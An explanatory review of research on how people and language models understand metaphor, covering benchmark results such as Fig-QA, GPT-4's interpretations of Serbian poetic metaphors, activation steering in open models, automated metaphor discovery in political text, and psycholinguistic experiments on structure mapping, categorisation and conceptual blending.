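Emmy Liu and colleagues published the Fig-QA collection in 2022. In a typical item, the reader sees "The clothing has the smell of a crowded gym" and chooses between "The clothing smells awful" and "The clothing smells pleasant". Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, gave the test to GPT-4 and compared its score with those Liu and colleagues had reported for people and earlier models. Sanchez-Bayona later used Fig-QA with newer open models, but asked a yes-or-no question about one paraphrase at a time. Guessing would score about 50% in either format.

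| Who or what took the test | Year of test | Format | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2022 | Choice of two | 94.42% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (2020), no examples | 2022 | Choice of two | 68.41% |
| RoBERTa (2019), after training on 8,016 similar metaphors | 2022 | Choice of two | 90.32% |
| GPT-4 (2023), no examples | 2023 | Choice of two | 91.27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 2025 | Yes or no | 89.48% |
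| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 2025 | Yes or no | 85.24% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 2025 | Yes or no | 81.58% |

The jump in scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4 partly reflects a change in method. Liu and colleagues joined each paraphrase to its metaphor with the words "that is to say" and took the sentence to which GPT-3 gave the higher probability as its answer. Ichien and colleagues asked GPT-4 which paraphrase was better. GPT-4 rejected both options 3.35% of the time, and Ichien and colleagues marked these responses wrong. When it did choose, it was right about 94.4% of the time, almost exactly the human score, though the metaphors for which it rejected both options may have been harder than average.

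Scores also depend on the prompt. In Sanchez-Bayona's tests, the small Llama 3 8B (2024) scored 58.04% with a couple of examples in the prompt, and 76.17% when the prompt also explained the task in steps. GPT-3's low score might also have been higher with a better prompt.

Memorised answers probably don't explain GPT-4's result. Liu and colleagues released Fig-QA in June 2022, and the training data for the version of GPT-4 that Ichien and colleagues used ended in September 2021. But paid online workers wrote the metaphors, many of which are probably variations on familiar ones.

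High scores on Fig-QA are weaker evidence of selection than they seem, because the two paraphrases are usually opposites. A model that has learned only that crowded gyms are unpleasant can reject "The clothing smells pleasant" without working out that the smell is what carries over. A similar item comparing the campaign to a circus would offer "chaotic" and "orderly". Offering "chaotic" and "highly trained" would test selection better, since both are true of circuses and the model would have to select the one the speaker meant.

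*DAMETA*, a benchmark of 900 Danish metaphors, comes closer to this. Each item has four paraphrases written by people: one that is correct, one that takes the metaphor literally, one that is figurative but wrong, and one that contradicts the correct reading. The wrong figurative option matters most for selection, because a model can't eliminate it just by noticing that the sentence is a metaphor.

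Models from 2025 and 2026 still have difficulty with some figurative language. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) tested whether models could pick the right English translation of figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic (Darija). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) got the best score, 66.51%, when given the surrounding context. Without context, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) did best, with 60.76%. Not all of these expressions are metaphors, and a model may fail because it knows too little Darija rather than because it can't select features. The results also show that choosing a meaning can be easier than stating it. One model, Fanar, picked the right translation 55.74% of the time but received poor ratings for the translations it wrote itself.

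### GPT-4 and the Serbian poems

Ichien and colleagues also had GPT-4 write its own interpretations of metaphors that were unlikely to have a stock meaning in English. A literary expert had collected 55 of them from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Serbian poems. The researchers put each into the form of "A cemetery is a sad theatre" and had it translated. Serbian speakers considered the originals apt, but few already knew them.

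Because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, Ichien and colleagues could only check indirectly whether the metaphors were new to it:

- They asked GPT-4 about two publications that discussed some of the metaphors. It recognised one of them, but when they asked for examples from it, it made some up.
- They asked GPT-4, in Serbian, about the 65 original poems. It said it could analyse 14. They then gave it those 14 with the lines containing the metaphors removed, and it could not supply the missing lines of any of them.
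- They searched Google for the exact English wording of each metaphor. They found 19 of the 55 in texts published online before 2022, including "Love is radiance", which another poet had used.

These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 was reciting interpretations. It could still have learned from similar metaphors, as a human reader of poetry does.

For comparison, 39 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles interpreted the same metaphors. Each student saw one version of each metaphor, either the original or one with source and target reversed. GPT-4 interpreted all 110 versions in March 2023, each in a new chat. The instructions called the metaphors "expressions", so neither the students nor GPT-4 were told to look for a metaphor. GPT-4 tended to write more than the students, so the researchers asked it for a single short sentence.

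Three raters then scored the interpretations without knowing that a machine had written any of them. An interpretation got 2 points if it applied properties of the source that fit the target well, 1 if the properties were less appropriate, and 0 if it was blank or made no comparison. This measures selection much better than Fig-QA does because an interpretation loses a point for carrying over the wrong properties. For "A waterfall is a wild, unbridled horse", GPT-4 wrote about the untamed, powerful energy of nature and did not mention hooves or manes.

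GPT-4's average score was higher than every student's. The statistical evidence is weaker than this suggests, because GPT-4 counts as a single participant and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The students were also working for course credit and may not have tried very hard. Both GPT-4 and the students did better on metaphors that had appeared online, but GPT-4's advantage was no larger on these, which counts against the idea that it had simply memorised them.

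When given a reversed metaphor such as "A butterfly is a man", people often answered as if it were "A man is a butterfly", writing that a man goes through many phases of growth. Students restored the original meaning in 50% of their responses to reversed metaphors, and GPT-4 did so in 56%. They tended to restore the same metaphors, with a correlation of 0.79. Ichien and colleagues attribute this to cooperation, since a listener who assumes that the speaker is trying to be informative will look for a sensible reading of an odd sentence. A program that ignored word order could also give the same reading for both versions, but that would not explain why GPT-4 did not restore the original meaning in the other 44% of its responses.

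Ichien and colleagues then gave GPT-4 eight short English poems that were not available when its training data ended. A poet and editor, who didn't know that a machine had written the interpretations, graded seven of them excellent and one good. Three of the poems were the critic's own. One of the others, about a stone skimming across water, reflects on life and mortality. GPT-4 said the speaker begins as the child watching the stone and becomes the stone, which matched what the poem's author intended. This is a correspondence between elements of a source and a target, and GPT-4 produced it for a poem it had probably never seen. The critic complained that the interpretations had no flair and conveyed little of how the poems feel. After finishing all eight, he suspected that an AI had written the interpretations.

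### Changing how a model reads a sentence

Good interpretations don't reveal how a model produced them. Researchers can study the process more directly in open models, whose weights are public, by changing a model's internal vectors and observing the effect on its answers. Li and colleagues did this with models released in 2023 and 2024.

They first looked for where a model keeps the information that a sentence is metaphorical. They ran it on "The wit is dry" and saved its vectors. They then ran it on "The skin is dry", replaced one vector at a time with the saved one, and measured how far the answer shifted from "literal" towards "metaphoric". Replacing the vector for "skin" had a strong effect, as expected, and so did replacing the vector for the last token before the answer. The other influential position was the full stop, which follows both the noun and the adjective, so the model can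 have combined information from the two by then. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect at the full stop was strongest at layer 11.

Li and colleagues next tried to turn this information up or down. They averaged the full-stop vectors for metaphorical sentences, did the same for literal ones, and added the difference to the vector, h, of a new sentence:

h_steered = h + α(μ_met − μ_lit)

The μ's are the two averages, and α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting the difference steers the model towards a literal reading. In a more selective method, Li and colleagues used training to find a small part of the vector, 16 or 32 dimensions out of thousands, that could flip the model's answer, and replaced only that part. This worked better when they trained on eight kinds of adjective, such as temperature, taste and texture, than on one kind alone. With equal amounts of training data, training on all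 eight kinds still worked better for six of them in Gemma 2 9B. The models therefore seem to represent metaphor partly in a general way, not just adjective by adjective.

The table shows results for sentences such as "The welcome was warm" and "The coffee was warm". The corrected answers come from the detection task. For the last two columns, the model had to explain what the adjective meant, and Li and colleagues added the average difference at five times its normal strength.

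| Model | Detection accuracy before steering | Wrong answers corrected by the average difference | Wrong answers corrected by the small part | Literal explanations made metaphorical | Metaphorical explanations made literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1% | 75% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 54% | 71% | 44% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.7% | 57% | 65% | 34% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.4% | 64% | 45% | 52% | 28% |
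| Mixtral 8×7B | 82.5% | 72% | 61% | 38% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.5% | 62% | 61% | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.1% | 88% | 91% | 29% | 8% |

The corrections show that the internal difference between metaphorical and literal sentences affects what the model says. A model may not be able to fix its own mistakes this way, because Li and colleagues already knew the right label and steered each wrong answer towards it. The figures for explanations are less certain. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, classified each explanation as literal or metaphorical, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 79 of the 100 that the researcher checked.

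Before steering, Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy", said of a pavement, as extremely cold and slippery. After steering, it answered "extremely cold and unfriendly", and it explained "heated", said of a washer, as having a high temperature, "often due to strong emotions". "Unfriendly" is the right feature to carry over from ice to a stare or a welcome, but it makes no sense for a pavement. Steering seems to have brought out the adjective's usual figurative meaning whether or not it suited the target. Because the intervention was artificial, these results don't show that the model ignores the target when it isn't steered.

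Li and colleagues also looked for a difference in how models internally represent apt and inapt paraphrases, such as "The puzzle is difficult" and "The puzzle is easy" for "The puzzle is rocket science". This test is closer to the problem of selection. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering moved the probabilities by 36% in one direction and 56% in the other, where 100% would be a complete reversal. But it seldom changed the answers. In the four models for which such changes are reported, steering made the model accept 4% to 19% of the inapt paraphrases it had correctly rejected. The inapt paraphrases are again mostly opposites, so the difference could also represent whether two statements agree, which a model must also track for literal sentences.

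### Finding mappings in news and political speech

Some researchers now use language models to collect metaphors from large bodies of text and identify the mappings behind them. *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (Leto, Das and colleagues, 2026) did this with tweets about immigration and news articles about gun control and abortion, using Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025.

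The program extracts pairs of a verb and a noun, such as "burden" and "taxes", and has the model judge whether the verb is metaphorical. The model then lists what the metaphor implies about the problem, its cause, who is in the wrong, and what to do about it. For taxes as a burden, the implied remedy is to lighten the load by cutting them. The model also assigns the noun to a group, such as taxpayers or immigrants, and classifies the verb by whether its literal meaning mainly involves movement, force or balance. The program then clusters metaphors with similar implications, and penalises clusters that mix different groups of nouns or different kinds of verb.

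One cluster contained tweets that described immigrants as pouring in or flooding the country, and one whose writer asked how to stem the tide. Leto and colleagues labelled it "immigration is a natural disaster". They labelled another cluster, in which tweets described immigrants as draining the country, sapping it or sucking it dry, "immigrants are parasites". Scholars had already described both metaphors, so it is reassuring that the program found them without a list of what to look for.

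Two people checked 100 of the model's interpretations on each subject. They gave one point each for plausible implications, for implications that related to the metaphor, and for three correct labels. In a second check, they saw interpretations of three metaphors, two from the same cluster and one from outside it, and had to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

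| Subject | Average score for interpretations, out of 5 | Odd one out found |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 3.76 | 82% |
| Gun control | 4.12 | 61% |
| Abortion | 4.23 | 74% |

These results are encouraging for a small model, and the implications it writes resemble the further inferences a listener might draw. But the score out of 5 combines the implications with the labels, and the odd-one-out test measures whether the model's interpretations resemble one another, not whether they are correct. Many of the errors on immigration arose because the model often labelled the target of a metaphor hostile to immigration "Anti-Immigration Stance", whatever the noun was. The label captured the speaker's attitude but not what the metaphor was about. The method also covers only verbs paired with nouns, so it would miss "The campaign is a circus".

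Knowing a metaphor's source and target is not enough to tell which associations carry over. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann, 2026) gives the example of "flood" and "tide", which both describe immigrants as water. A flood fills a place and has to be stopped, while a tide is a natural feature of the coast and may even lift boats. Otmakhova and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa to identify both the source and the more specific situation that a word evokes, such as filling or hunting. In tweets about immigration, conservatives favoured "flooding" and "overflow", while liberals more often wrote of a "trickle" or "streams". Both sides also used animal metaphors, but conservatives wrote of swarms and nests, while liberals wrote of people who were hunted or treated like animals.

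Otmakhova and colleagues checked the program on new material by showing online workers 416 sentences from New York Times coverage of climate change. The program's choice of source matched the final human label 88% of the time, but the F1 score averaged over all sources, with rare ones counting as much as common ones, was only 0.64. The workers chose from a short list that included the program's top two answers, which probably made agreement more likely. They could also answer that the source was something else or that there was no metaphor.

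Otmakhova and colleagues also asked a general-purpose language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 (2025), to do the whole analysis of the immigration tweets from a single set of instructions. It invented some categories and examples, and assigned "flood" to several different situations. They then asked it to find the water metaphors in tweets that were unlikely to contain any. It listed nearly the same situations as before, with examples that either had nothing to do with water or were not in the tweets at all. Claude had evidently learned which features of water people usually apply to immigration, and it reported them whether or not they appeared in the tweets.

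## Whether shared structure is enough to fix a metaphor's meaning

According to structure mapping, once a listener has matched the circus with the campaign, the match determines which inferences are available. In rival theories, the selection depends partly on either the category that the source names or the point that the speaker wants to make. The theories also differ on when the source and target take on different roles. In structure mapping, the listener first looks for what the two concepts share, and which one is the source doesn't matter at that stage. In the category-based theory, the source supplies a category and the listener places the target in it, so the two concepts have different roles from the beginning.

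### What readers notice in the first half-second

Wolff and Gentner (2011), in *Structure-Mapping in Metaphor Comprehension*, tested the difference by interrupting readers early. They used 32 metaphors with a strong preferred order, such as "Some suburbs are parasites". Students shown both orders side by side chose the normal one 92% of the time.

In the new experiments, each sentence stayed on the screen for a fixed time. The student then had 400 milliseconds (ms) to press a key for "comprehensible" or "incomprehensible". Half the metaphors were reversed, as in "Some parasites are suburbs". The experiments also included literal sentences, such as "Some birds are robins", and scrambled metaphors, such as "Some rumors are jails", to check that students had begun to understand what they read. The table shows how often students judged each kind of sentence comprehensible.

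| Students | Time on screen | Literal | Normal metaphor | Reversed metaphor | Scrambled metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,200 ms | 95% | 52% | 37% | 5% |
| Same 32 | 1,800 ms | 98% | 63% | 32% | 7% |
| 48 | 600 ms | 88% | 39% | 36% | 17% |
| Same 48 | 1,600 ms | 99% | 52% | 35% | 6% |
| 32 | 500 ms | 75% | 36% | 37% | 21% |
| Same 32 | 1,600 ms | 94% | 55% | 29% | 11% |

At 500 and 600 ms, readers understood normal and reversed metaphors about equally well, and both better than scrambled ones. By 1,600 ms, the normal order had a clear advantage. This is what should happen if readers align the two concepts before projecting anything from one to the other. Suburbs and parasites both depend on a host, so readers can align them in either order. But only the normal order, "suburbs are parasites", lets readers then project something useful from the source, that suburbs harm the city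 they depend on.

Simple association between the paired words seems unlikely to explain the early results. Wolff and Gentner checked for it using latent semantic analysis, the same kind of word vectors that Kintsch used. The average cosine was 0.06 for the metaphors' word pairs and 0.04 for the scrambled pairs, compared with 0.46 for the literal ones. In a separate test, 24 students recognised the second word of a metaphor no faster than the second word of a scrambled pair.

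A category theorist could question how much the early results show. Each student saw only four normal and four reversed metaphors at the shorter time, and at 500 ms they missed the deadline on more than 40% of them. That leaves about two usable answers of each kind per student, which makes a difference hard to detect, although the same pattern appeared in two experiments. Students were also told during practice that they were wrong if they accepted a reversed metaphor. This can't explain why the two orders were equal early on, but it may have exaggerated the later preference.

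A more serious possibility is that the students hadn't yet taken in the word order. None of the control sentences tests this, since "Some robins are birds" is as acceptable as "Some birds are robins". Readers may also have swapped the nouns back, as students and GPT-4 often did with the reversed Serbian metaphors. Either way, the two orders would seem equally comprehensible even if the reader later found a category.

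The category theorist would then have to explain how readers noticed so quickly that suburbs go with parasites but rumours don't go with jails. Bowdle and Gentner describe a later version of category theory in which the target helps from the start. The source suggests several categories, while the target suggests which kinds of property would be informative about it. Wolff and Gentner object that the two concepts still have different roles in this version, so reversing them should matter immediately. On balance, the experiments favour early alignment, but they would be much more convincing with a control for word order.

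### From comparison to category

Bowdle and Gentner think that people use both comparison and categorisation, depending on how established the metaphor is, a hypothesis they call the *career of metaphor*. Someone who hears "An obsession is a tumor" for the first time has to align the two concepts, and finds that both grow inside a person and cause harm. "Doubt is a tumor" and "A grudge is a tumor" lead to the same shared structure. After enough repetition, this structure becomes a second meaning of "tumor", which a listener can apply directly as a category.

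"Gold mine" has already come to mean any source of something valuable. Most people who call a film a "blockbuster" don't even know that the word once referred to a bomb that could destroy a city block. By contrast, "The sun is a tangerine" probably won't give "tangerine" a new meaning, because being round and being orange are unconnected and don't suggest a useful category.

To test the hypothesis, Bowdle and Gentner assumed that "is like" invites a comparison and "is" invites a categorisation. In their first experiment, 16 students rated their preference between the two wordings on a ten-point scale, where higher numbers favoured "is". Novel metaphors averaged 2.81, close to the 2.72 for literal comparisons. Conventional metaphors averaged 4.35, which is nearer to "is" but still on the "is like" side of the scale.

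The third experiment tried to make metaphors conventional within a single session. Forty-eight students read two sentences such as "An acrobat is like a butterfly" and "A figure skater is like a butterfly", then completed a third like them. Later they rated whether "is" or "is like" suited a new sentence, such as one comparing a ballerina to a butterfly. Their average preference for "is" was 3.87, compared with 3.52 for sources they hadn't practised. Practice with literal comparisons, such as "A moth is like a butterfly", had no reliable effect. The shift is small, but it is impressive that three similes moved students at all towards a wording they hadn't practised.

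Bowdle and Gentner timed how long 32 students took to understand metaphors worded with "is" and with "is like". The students understood novel metaphors faster with "is like" and conventional ones faster with "is". Glucksberg and Haught (2006), in *Can Florida Become Like the Next Florida?*, then challenged the idea that novelty explains the difference. Their title refers to a 2004 warning by the chair of a Florida election reform group that the state was heading towards "being the next Florida". He meant that it could have another disputed presidential vote like that of 2000. The remark makes sense although it is new, but "being like the next Florida" does not, because there is no literal next Florida to compare anything with.

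Glucksberg and Haught made more examples of this kind by adding an adjective to each of the 16 novel metaphors from the timing experiment. Each adjective suited only the target. "A newspaper is a telescope" became "A newspaper is a daily telescope", and since no telescope is daily, the reader has no literal source to compare with the newspaper. Sixteen students read the original and altered sentences.

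| Year | Kind of sentence | Time with "is like" | Time with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Novel, such as "A newspaper is a telescope" | 2,871 ms | 3,245 ms |
| 2005 | Conventional, such as "A soldier is a pawn" | 2,257 ms | 2,063 ms |
| 2006 | The same novel metaphors | 3,318 ms | 3,786 ms |
| 2006 | Novel metaphors with an added adjective | 5,171 ms | 4,535 ms |

The students were again faster with the original metaphors when these used "is like", but faster with the altered ones when these used "is", although both sets were new to them. Glucksberg and Haught concluded that the deciding factor is whether the source readily suggests a category, and that a good metaphor can work as a categorisation the first time someone hears it.

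Bowdle and Gentner had considered a similar objection, that their novel metaphors were worse. Students rated them less apt than the conventional ones (4.18 against 6.54 out of 10). But among the novel metaphors, the more apt a sentence was, the more strongly students preferred "is like" (a correlation of −0.65), which is the opposite of what the category theory predicts. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because there were only 16 sentences.

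The altered sentences are also rather strange. An adjective like "advertising" in "A billboard is an advertising wart" reminds the reader what the target is for, and so helps select what carries over. Even with "is", readers took about three-quarters of a second longer on these sentences than on the originals, which suggests that they had to work out a category instead of using one they already had. They could have worked it out by aligning a billboard with a wart.

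Both experiments also assume that the way people process a metaphor matches its grammatical form, and the evidence for that is mixed. Bowdle and Gentner expected that explanations of conventional metaphors would mention both concepts more often after "is like", as in "Both obsessions and tumors grow inside you", but the difference was too small to be reliable. They suggested that categorisation is so fast for conventional metaphors that it finishes first whichever wording people read.

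Glucksberg and Haught (2006), in *On the Relation Between Metaphor and Simile*, went further and called comparison theories "fundamentally flawed", because a metaphor can't always be reworded as a simile. This is a strong objection to the idea that every metaphor is a shortened simile, but a weaker one to structure mapping, since Bowdle and Gentner think categorisation also works by alignment, with the target matched to an abstract category rather than to a literal tumor or telescope. The adjective experiment shows that their rule about novelty is too simple, but not that people can choose a category without matching anything.

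### When a valid analogy makes a poor metaphor

Ichien and Holyoak tested whether structure is enough in a more direct way, by giving people analogies and metaphors with exactly the same structure. They started from analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D" and turned each into a metaphor of the form "A is the C of B". Rearranging the terms gives four analogies, all equally valid, and four corresponding metaphors:

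| Analogy | Metaphor |
|---|---|
| Amnesia is to memory as an eraser is to a pencil | Amnesia is an eraser of memory |
| An eraser is to a pencil as amnesia is to memory | An eraser is the amnesia of a pencil |
| Memory is to amnesia as a pencil is to an eraser | Memory is the pencil of amnesia |
| A pencil is to an eraser as memory is to amnesia | A pencil is the memory of an eraser |

Only the first metaphor is any good. Ichien and Holyoak call the second odd at best and the last two virtually meaningless.

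They used 20 sets of words in five experiments with English speakers recruited online:

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result for metaphors | Result for analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | Rate how good each expression is | Odds of a higher rating about 6 times as great if valid | About 14 times as great |
| 2a | 99 | Arrange words into the most meaningful expression | 64% valid | 83% valid |
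| 2b | 100 | Arrange words into the best metaphor or analogy | 60% valid | 78% valid |
| 2c | 100 | The same, with three blanks in both formats | 58% valid | 69% valid |
| 3 | 300 | Choose the missing last word | 68% correct | 76% correct |

In Experiment 1, each person rated ten metaphors and ten analogies on a seven-point scale from "terrible" to "excellent". A fifth of them came from invalid arrangements, such as "A pocket is ash of a fireplace". Validity clearly raised the ratings of both metaphors and analogies. The odds in the table are converted from the paper's estimates, which are on a logarithmic scale.

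People's ratings varied much more among valid metaphors than among the matching analogies. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave "A constellation is a flock of a star" an average of 5.32 and "A star is a goose of a constellation" only 3.39, while the matching analogies scored 5.69 and 5.35. When Ichien and Holyoak took only the best metaphor from each set, the metaphors did as well as their matching analogies, with averages of 5.24 and 5.27. Turning an analogy into a metaphor therefore doesn't inherently make it worse, but most arrangements of the terms work less well as metaphors.

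In the three versions of Experiment 2, people dragged words into the blanks of a sentence. Four of the 24 possible arrangements were valid, so guessing would produce a valid one 17% of the time. People did far better than that in both formats. In Experiment 2a they also rated the expressions they had made, and valid ones had about 3.6 times the odds of a higher rating.

The experiment also measured the entropy of people's choices among the four valid arrangements. Entropy is zero if everyone chooses the same arrangement and rises as the choices become more even. It was between 1.12 and 1.19 for analogies and between 0.87 and 0.94 for metaphors. People preferred some valid metaphors to others but treated the valid analogies as more or less interchangeable.

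Ichien and Holyoak then looked for properties of the words that could explain these favourites. The main one was generality, which they measured by asking other people which words in each set were the most and least general. In good metaphors, the source tends to be more general than the target, as an eraser is more general than amnesia. The domain named in the sentence, such as memory, also tends to be more general than the target.

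In Experiment 1, the evidence that generality matters more for metaphors than for analogies was not statistically significant, but Experiment 2 gives firmer support. For each standard deviation by which the source was more general than the target, the odds that an expression was a metaphor rose by 31% to 40%. For the difference in generality between the domain and the target, the odds rose by 28% to 97%. Differences in how concrete the words were had no consistent effect, which fits poorly with the common view that metaphors use concrete things to explain abstract ones.

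In Experiment 3, people completed sentences such as "A polygraph is a thermometer of ____" by choosing from "honesty", "technology", "weather" and "cotton". They did slightly worse on metaphors than on analogies. Ichien and Holyoak admit that this may be because the analogies included an extra helpful word, here "temperature". The most tempting wrong answers were words associated with the first noun of the metaphor, such as "technology" with "polygraph".

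People with larger vocabularies and better scores on a test of visual patterns did better with both metaphors and analogies. In Experiment 2, the pattern test predicted performance on analogies more strongly than on metaphors, while vocabulary predicted both about equally. Metaphor seems to draw on analogical reasoning, but perhaps a little less than a formal analogy does.

Ichien and Holyoak conclude that a valid analogy is necessary but not sufficient for a good metaphor of this kind. The evidence supports "not sufficient" well, but "necessary" is a little strong, since people trying to produce the best metaphor chose an invalid arrangement about 40% of the time. Many of these choices were probably mistakes, because people with better reasoning and vocabulary scores made fewer of them.

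Nobody in these experiments had to explain what a metaphor meant, so the results show that structure doesn't determine which metaphors are good, but don't quite show that it doesn't determine what they mean. Structure mapping can also explain part of the preference for one order. Bowdle and Gentner argue that a reversed metaphor fails when the new source has nothing informative to project onto the new target. But SME has no measure of how general a concept is, and the finding that good sources are more general than their targets fits more naturally with the idea that the source names a category.

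### The surgeon and the butcher

"That surgeon is a butcher" means that the surgeon is incompetent. But neither surgeons nor butchers are typically incompetent, and cutting meat well takes skill. The meaning seems to come from neither concept, so researchers call it *emergent*. Emergent meanings are a problem for any theory in which a listener copies a feature of the source, and especially for Ortony's, in which both concepts must already have the feature.

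The linguist Gilles Fauconnier and the literary scholar Mark Turner explain emergent meaning through *conceptual blending*. As Coulson (2003) describes it in *Reasoning and Rhetoric*, a listener sets up a small, temporary model of each concept, called an input space. A third space contains what the two inputs have in common, and a fourth, the blend, combines some elements of each. The blend can develop features that neither input has.

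One of Coulson's examples is a newspaper cartoon from 2001 about John Ashcroft, the American attorney general, whose anti-terrorism policies restricted civil liberties. It shows the window of a department store called Ashcroft's, with a giant copy of the Bill of Rights marked "Reduced 60%". Coulson identifies three processes in understanding it:

- **Composition** puts elements from the two inputs together, so that the Bill of Rights becomes something the store sells.
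- **Completion** fills in details from general knowledge. Shops often carry their owners' names, so Ashcroft presumably owns this one.
- **Elaboration** runs the imagined scene forward, in this case to a sale at which the Bill of Rights is marked down.

A price cut is good news for shoppers, but the cartoon is a warning about lost rights. The reader gets that meaning by connecting the reduced price with what was happening in politics, not from anything about department stores.

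The theory can be applied to the surgeon in the same way. One input contains a surgeon who cuts a patient to heal, and the other a butcher who cuts a carcass to produce meat. Both contain a person who cuts flesh with a sharp tool. In the blend, someone in an operating theatre treats a living patient as a butcher treats a carcass. The listener imagines how the operation would go, sees that the patient would be harmed, and concludes that the surgeon is dangerously bad at the job.

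Structure mapping can reach the same conclusion without a fourth space. Bowdle and Gentner suggest that emergent features can arise when a listener redescribes two different relations so that they match. Their example is "Socrates was a midwife". A midwife helps a mother give birth to a child, and Socrates helped his students realise ideas. The listener can redescribe both "give birth to" and "realise" as "produce", and can then infer that the ideas had been developing inside the students, as a child does in its mother.

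When a surgeon is called a butcher, "carve" and "operate on" could both become "cut". A butcher cuts without regard for whether the body survives. This fact is connected to the match, so it carries over as a candidate inference that the surgeon cuts without regard for whether the patient survives. Incompetence isn't a feature of butchers and doesn't have to be part of the mapping, because listeners can infer it from knowing that surgery is meant to help the patient.

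This reply works, but it makes the mapping only an intermediate step, and the listener reaches the actual message by reasoning about the target. Gentner and Forbus already leave it to a process outside SME to check inferences. That process would also have to derive new inferences and choose among them, since a surgeon who cuts without regard for survival might be cruel rather than incompetent.

Blending theory describes where such meanings come from better than it predicts them. Coulson explains that readers of the cartoon use only a few facts about department stores, but the three processes don't specify which ones. Completion could as easily have added a returns policy, and a program would need a rule to leave it out. Structure mapping at least has such a rule, systematicity.

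The wording of a metaphor also seems to affect what emerges. Glucksberg and Haught report that people produce more emergent features, such as "cruel", when interpreting a metaphor than when interpreting the corresponding simile. A program that ignored the difference between "is" and "is like" would miss this effect. In the butcher's case, the meaning may no longer be emergent. English speakers say that a singer butchered a song, so many listeners probably have "does the job badly" stored as a sense of the word. That would explain why the sentence is easy to understand today, but not how the first listeners worked it out.

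### What a machine needs besides a mapping

A machine would need stored meanings and a procedure for finding new ones. The stored sense of "circus" covers most political uses, but not the CNN remark about the horrors outside the tent. Bowdle and Gentner suggest that listeners try the literal source and the stored category at the same time, and usually settle on the category because it is simpler to match. A machine could do the same if it could detect when the category left part of the sentence unexplained.

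A machine would also need to reason about the target after the mapping had finished. Distracting the crowd from its worries is part of a circus performer's job, so the mapping alone doesn't show that "the candidates' stunts distract the voters" is a criticism. To recognise that, the machine has to know that voters are supposed to be choosing a government.

Finally, it would need some idea of why the speaker chose the metaphor. Structure alone doesn't rule out the inference that the candidates are highly trained, but a listener who knows that the speaker is complaining rejects it at once. Kao and colleagues' model represents what a speaker wants to convey, which SME doesn't, but it leaves out the causes that SME represents.

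## Why symbolic systems depend on the way knowledge is written down

Applying SME's procedure to the circus sentence by hand produced the inference that the candidates' stunts distract the voters. The description of the circus used there mentioned distraction and left out the crew. But a circus also depends on a crew who know exactly when to move a trapeze or a safety net, so the description below is just as accurate. The campaign's description is unchanged.

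| Source: the circus | Target: the campaign |
|---|---|
| SeeksAttentionOf(performers, crowd) | SeeksAttentionOf(candidates, voters) |
| Stages(performers, circus stunts) | Stages(candidates, campaign stunts) |
| Causes[SeeksAttentionOf(performers, crowd), Stages(performers, circus stunts)] | Causes[SeeksAttentionOf(candidates, voters), Stages(candidates, campaign stunts)] |
| Causes[Stages(performers, circus stunts), Rehearses(crew, circus stunts)] | |
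| Causes[Stages(performers, circus stunts), Times(crew, circus stunts)] | |
| Causes[Stages(performers, circus stunts), Protects(crew, performers)] | |

The last three lines mean that because the performers stage stunts, the crew rehearses and times the stunts and protects the performers. These lines have no match in the campaign, so the mapping and its score of 5 stay the same.

The procedure now finds three circus statements that are connected to the mapping but have no counterpart in the campaign. The crew has no counterpart either. In such cases SME projects an unknown, which Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, gloss as "something like" the original. One of the three candidate inferences is therefore:

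Causes[Stages(candidates, campaign stunts), Rehearses(something like a crew, campaign stunts)]

Together, the three inferences imply that the campaign is well organised, with a staff that rehearses its events, keeps them on time and looks after the candidates.

The algorithm applied the same rules correctly to both descriptions, and we can't use the score to choose between the results. Whoever wrote the descriptions selected what carries over by deciding which facts about circuses to connect to the stunts.

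Putting all the facts into one long description wouldn't help much, because SME would then project all four inferences. It does rate each inference by its *support*, meaning how much of the mapping the inference is based on. Distraction would probably rate slightly higher, since the crowd has a counterpart and the crew doesn't. But adding a line about the campaign's staff could remove that advantage, even though the line has no bearing on what the speaker meant.

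### The case against ready-made descriptions

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) raised this as a general objection to SME in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. They use *high-level perception* to mean making sense of information at the level of concepts, as when someone recognises a threat on a chessboard or understands the Iran-Contra affair in terms of Watergate. People can perceive the same information differently depending on the context and their state of mind. For instance, a person probably has a single rich store of knowledge about DNA, but different analogies draw on very different parts of it.

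According to Chalmers and colleagues, anyone who prepares a description for SME has to make many somewhat arbitrary choices, and the program's results are highly sensitive to them. In every published example, the choices were just right for the analogy. Chalmers and colleagues made a similar complaint about BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws such as Kepler's third law of planetary motion. BACON received exactly the data it needed, whereas Kepler had to work out which data mattered.

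Chalmers and colleagues argued that a separate "representation module" could not supply SME's descriptions, even in principle, because perceiving a situation and mapping it onto another affect each other. For the circus sentence, a module that finished describing circuses before the comparison began would have no basis for including or omitting the crew. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) lists four processes that researchers widely consider necessary for analogy: finding a source, working out the mapping, transferring information and learning from the outcome. The list does not include building the descriptions, the process Chalmers and colleagues wanted to add.

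Their alternative was Copycat, a program that solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" Hofstadter proposed it in *The Copycat Project* (1984) and then developed it with Melanie Mitchell.

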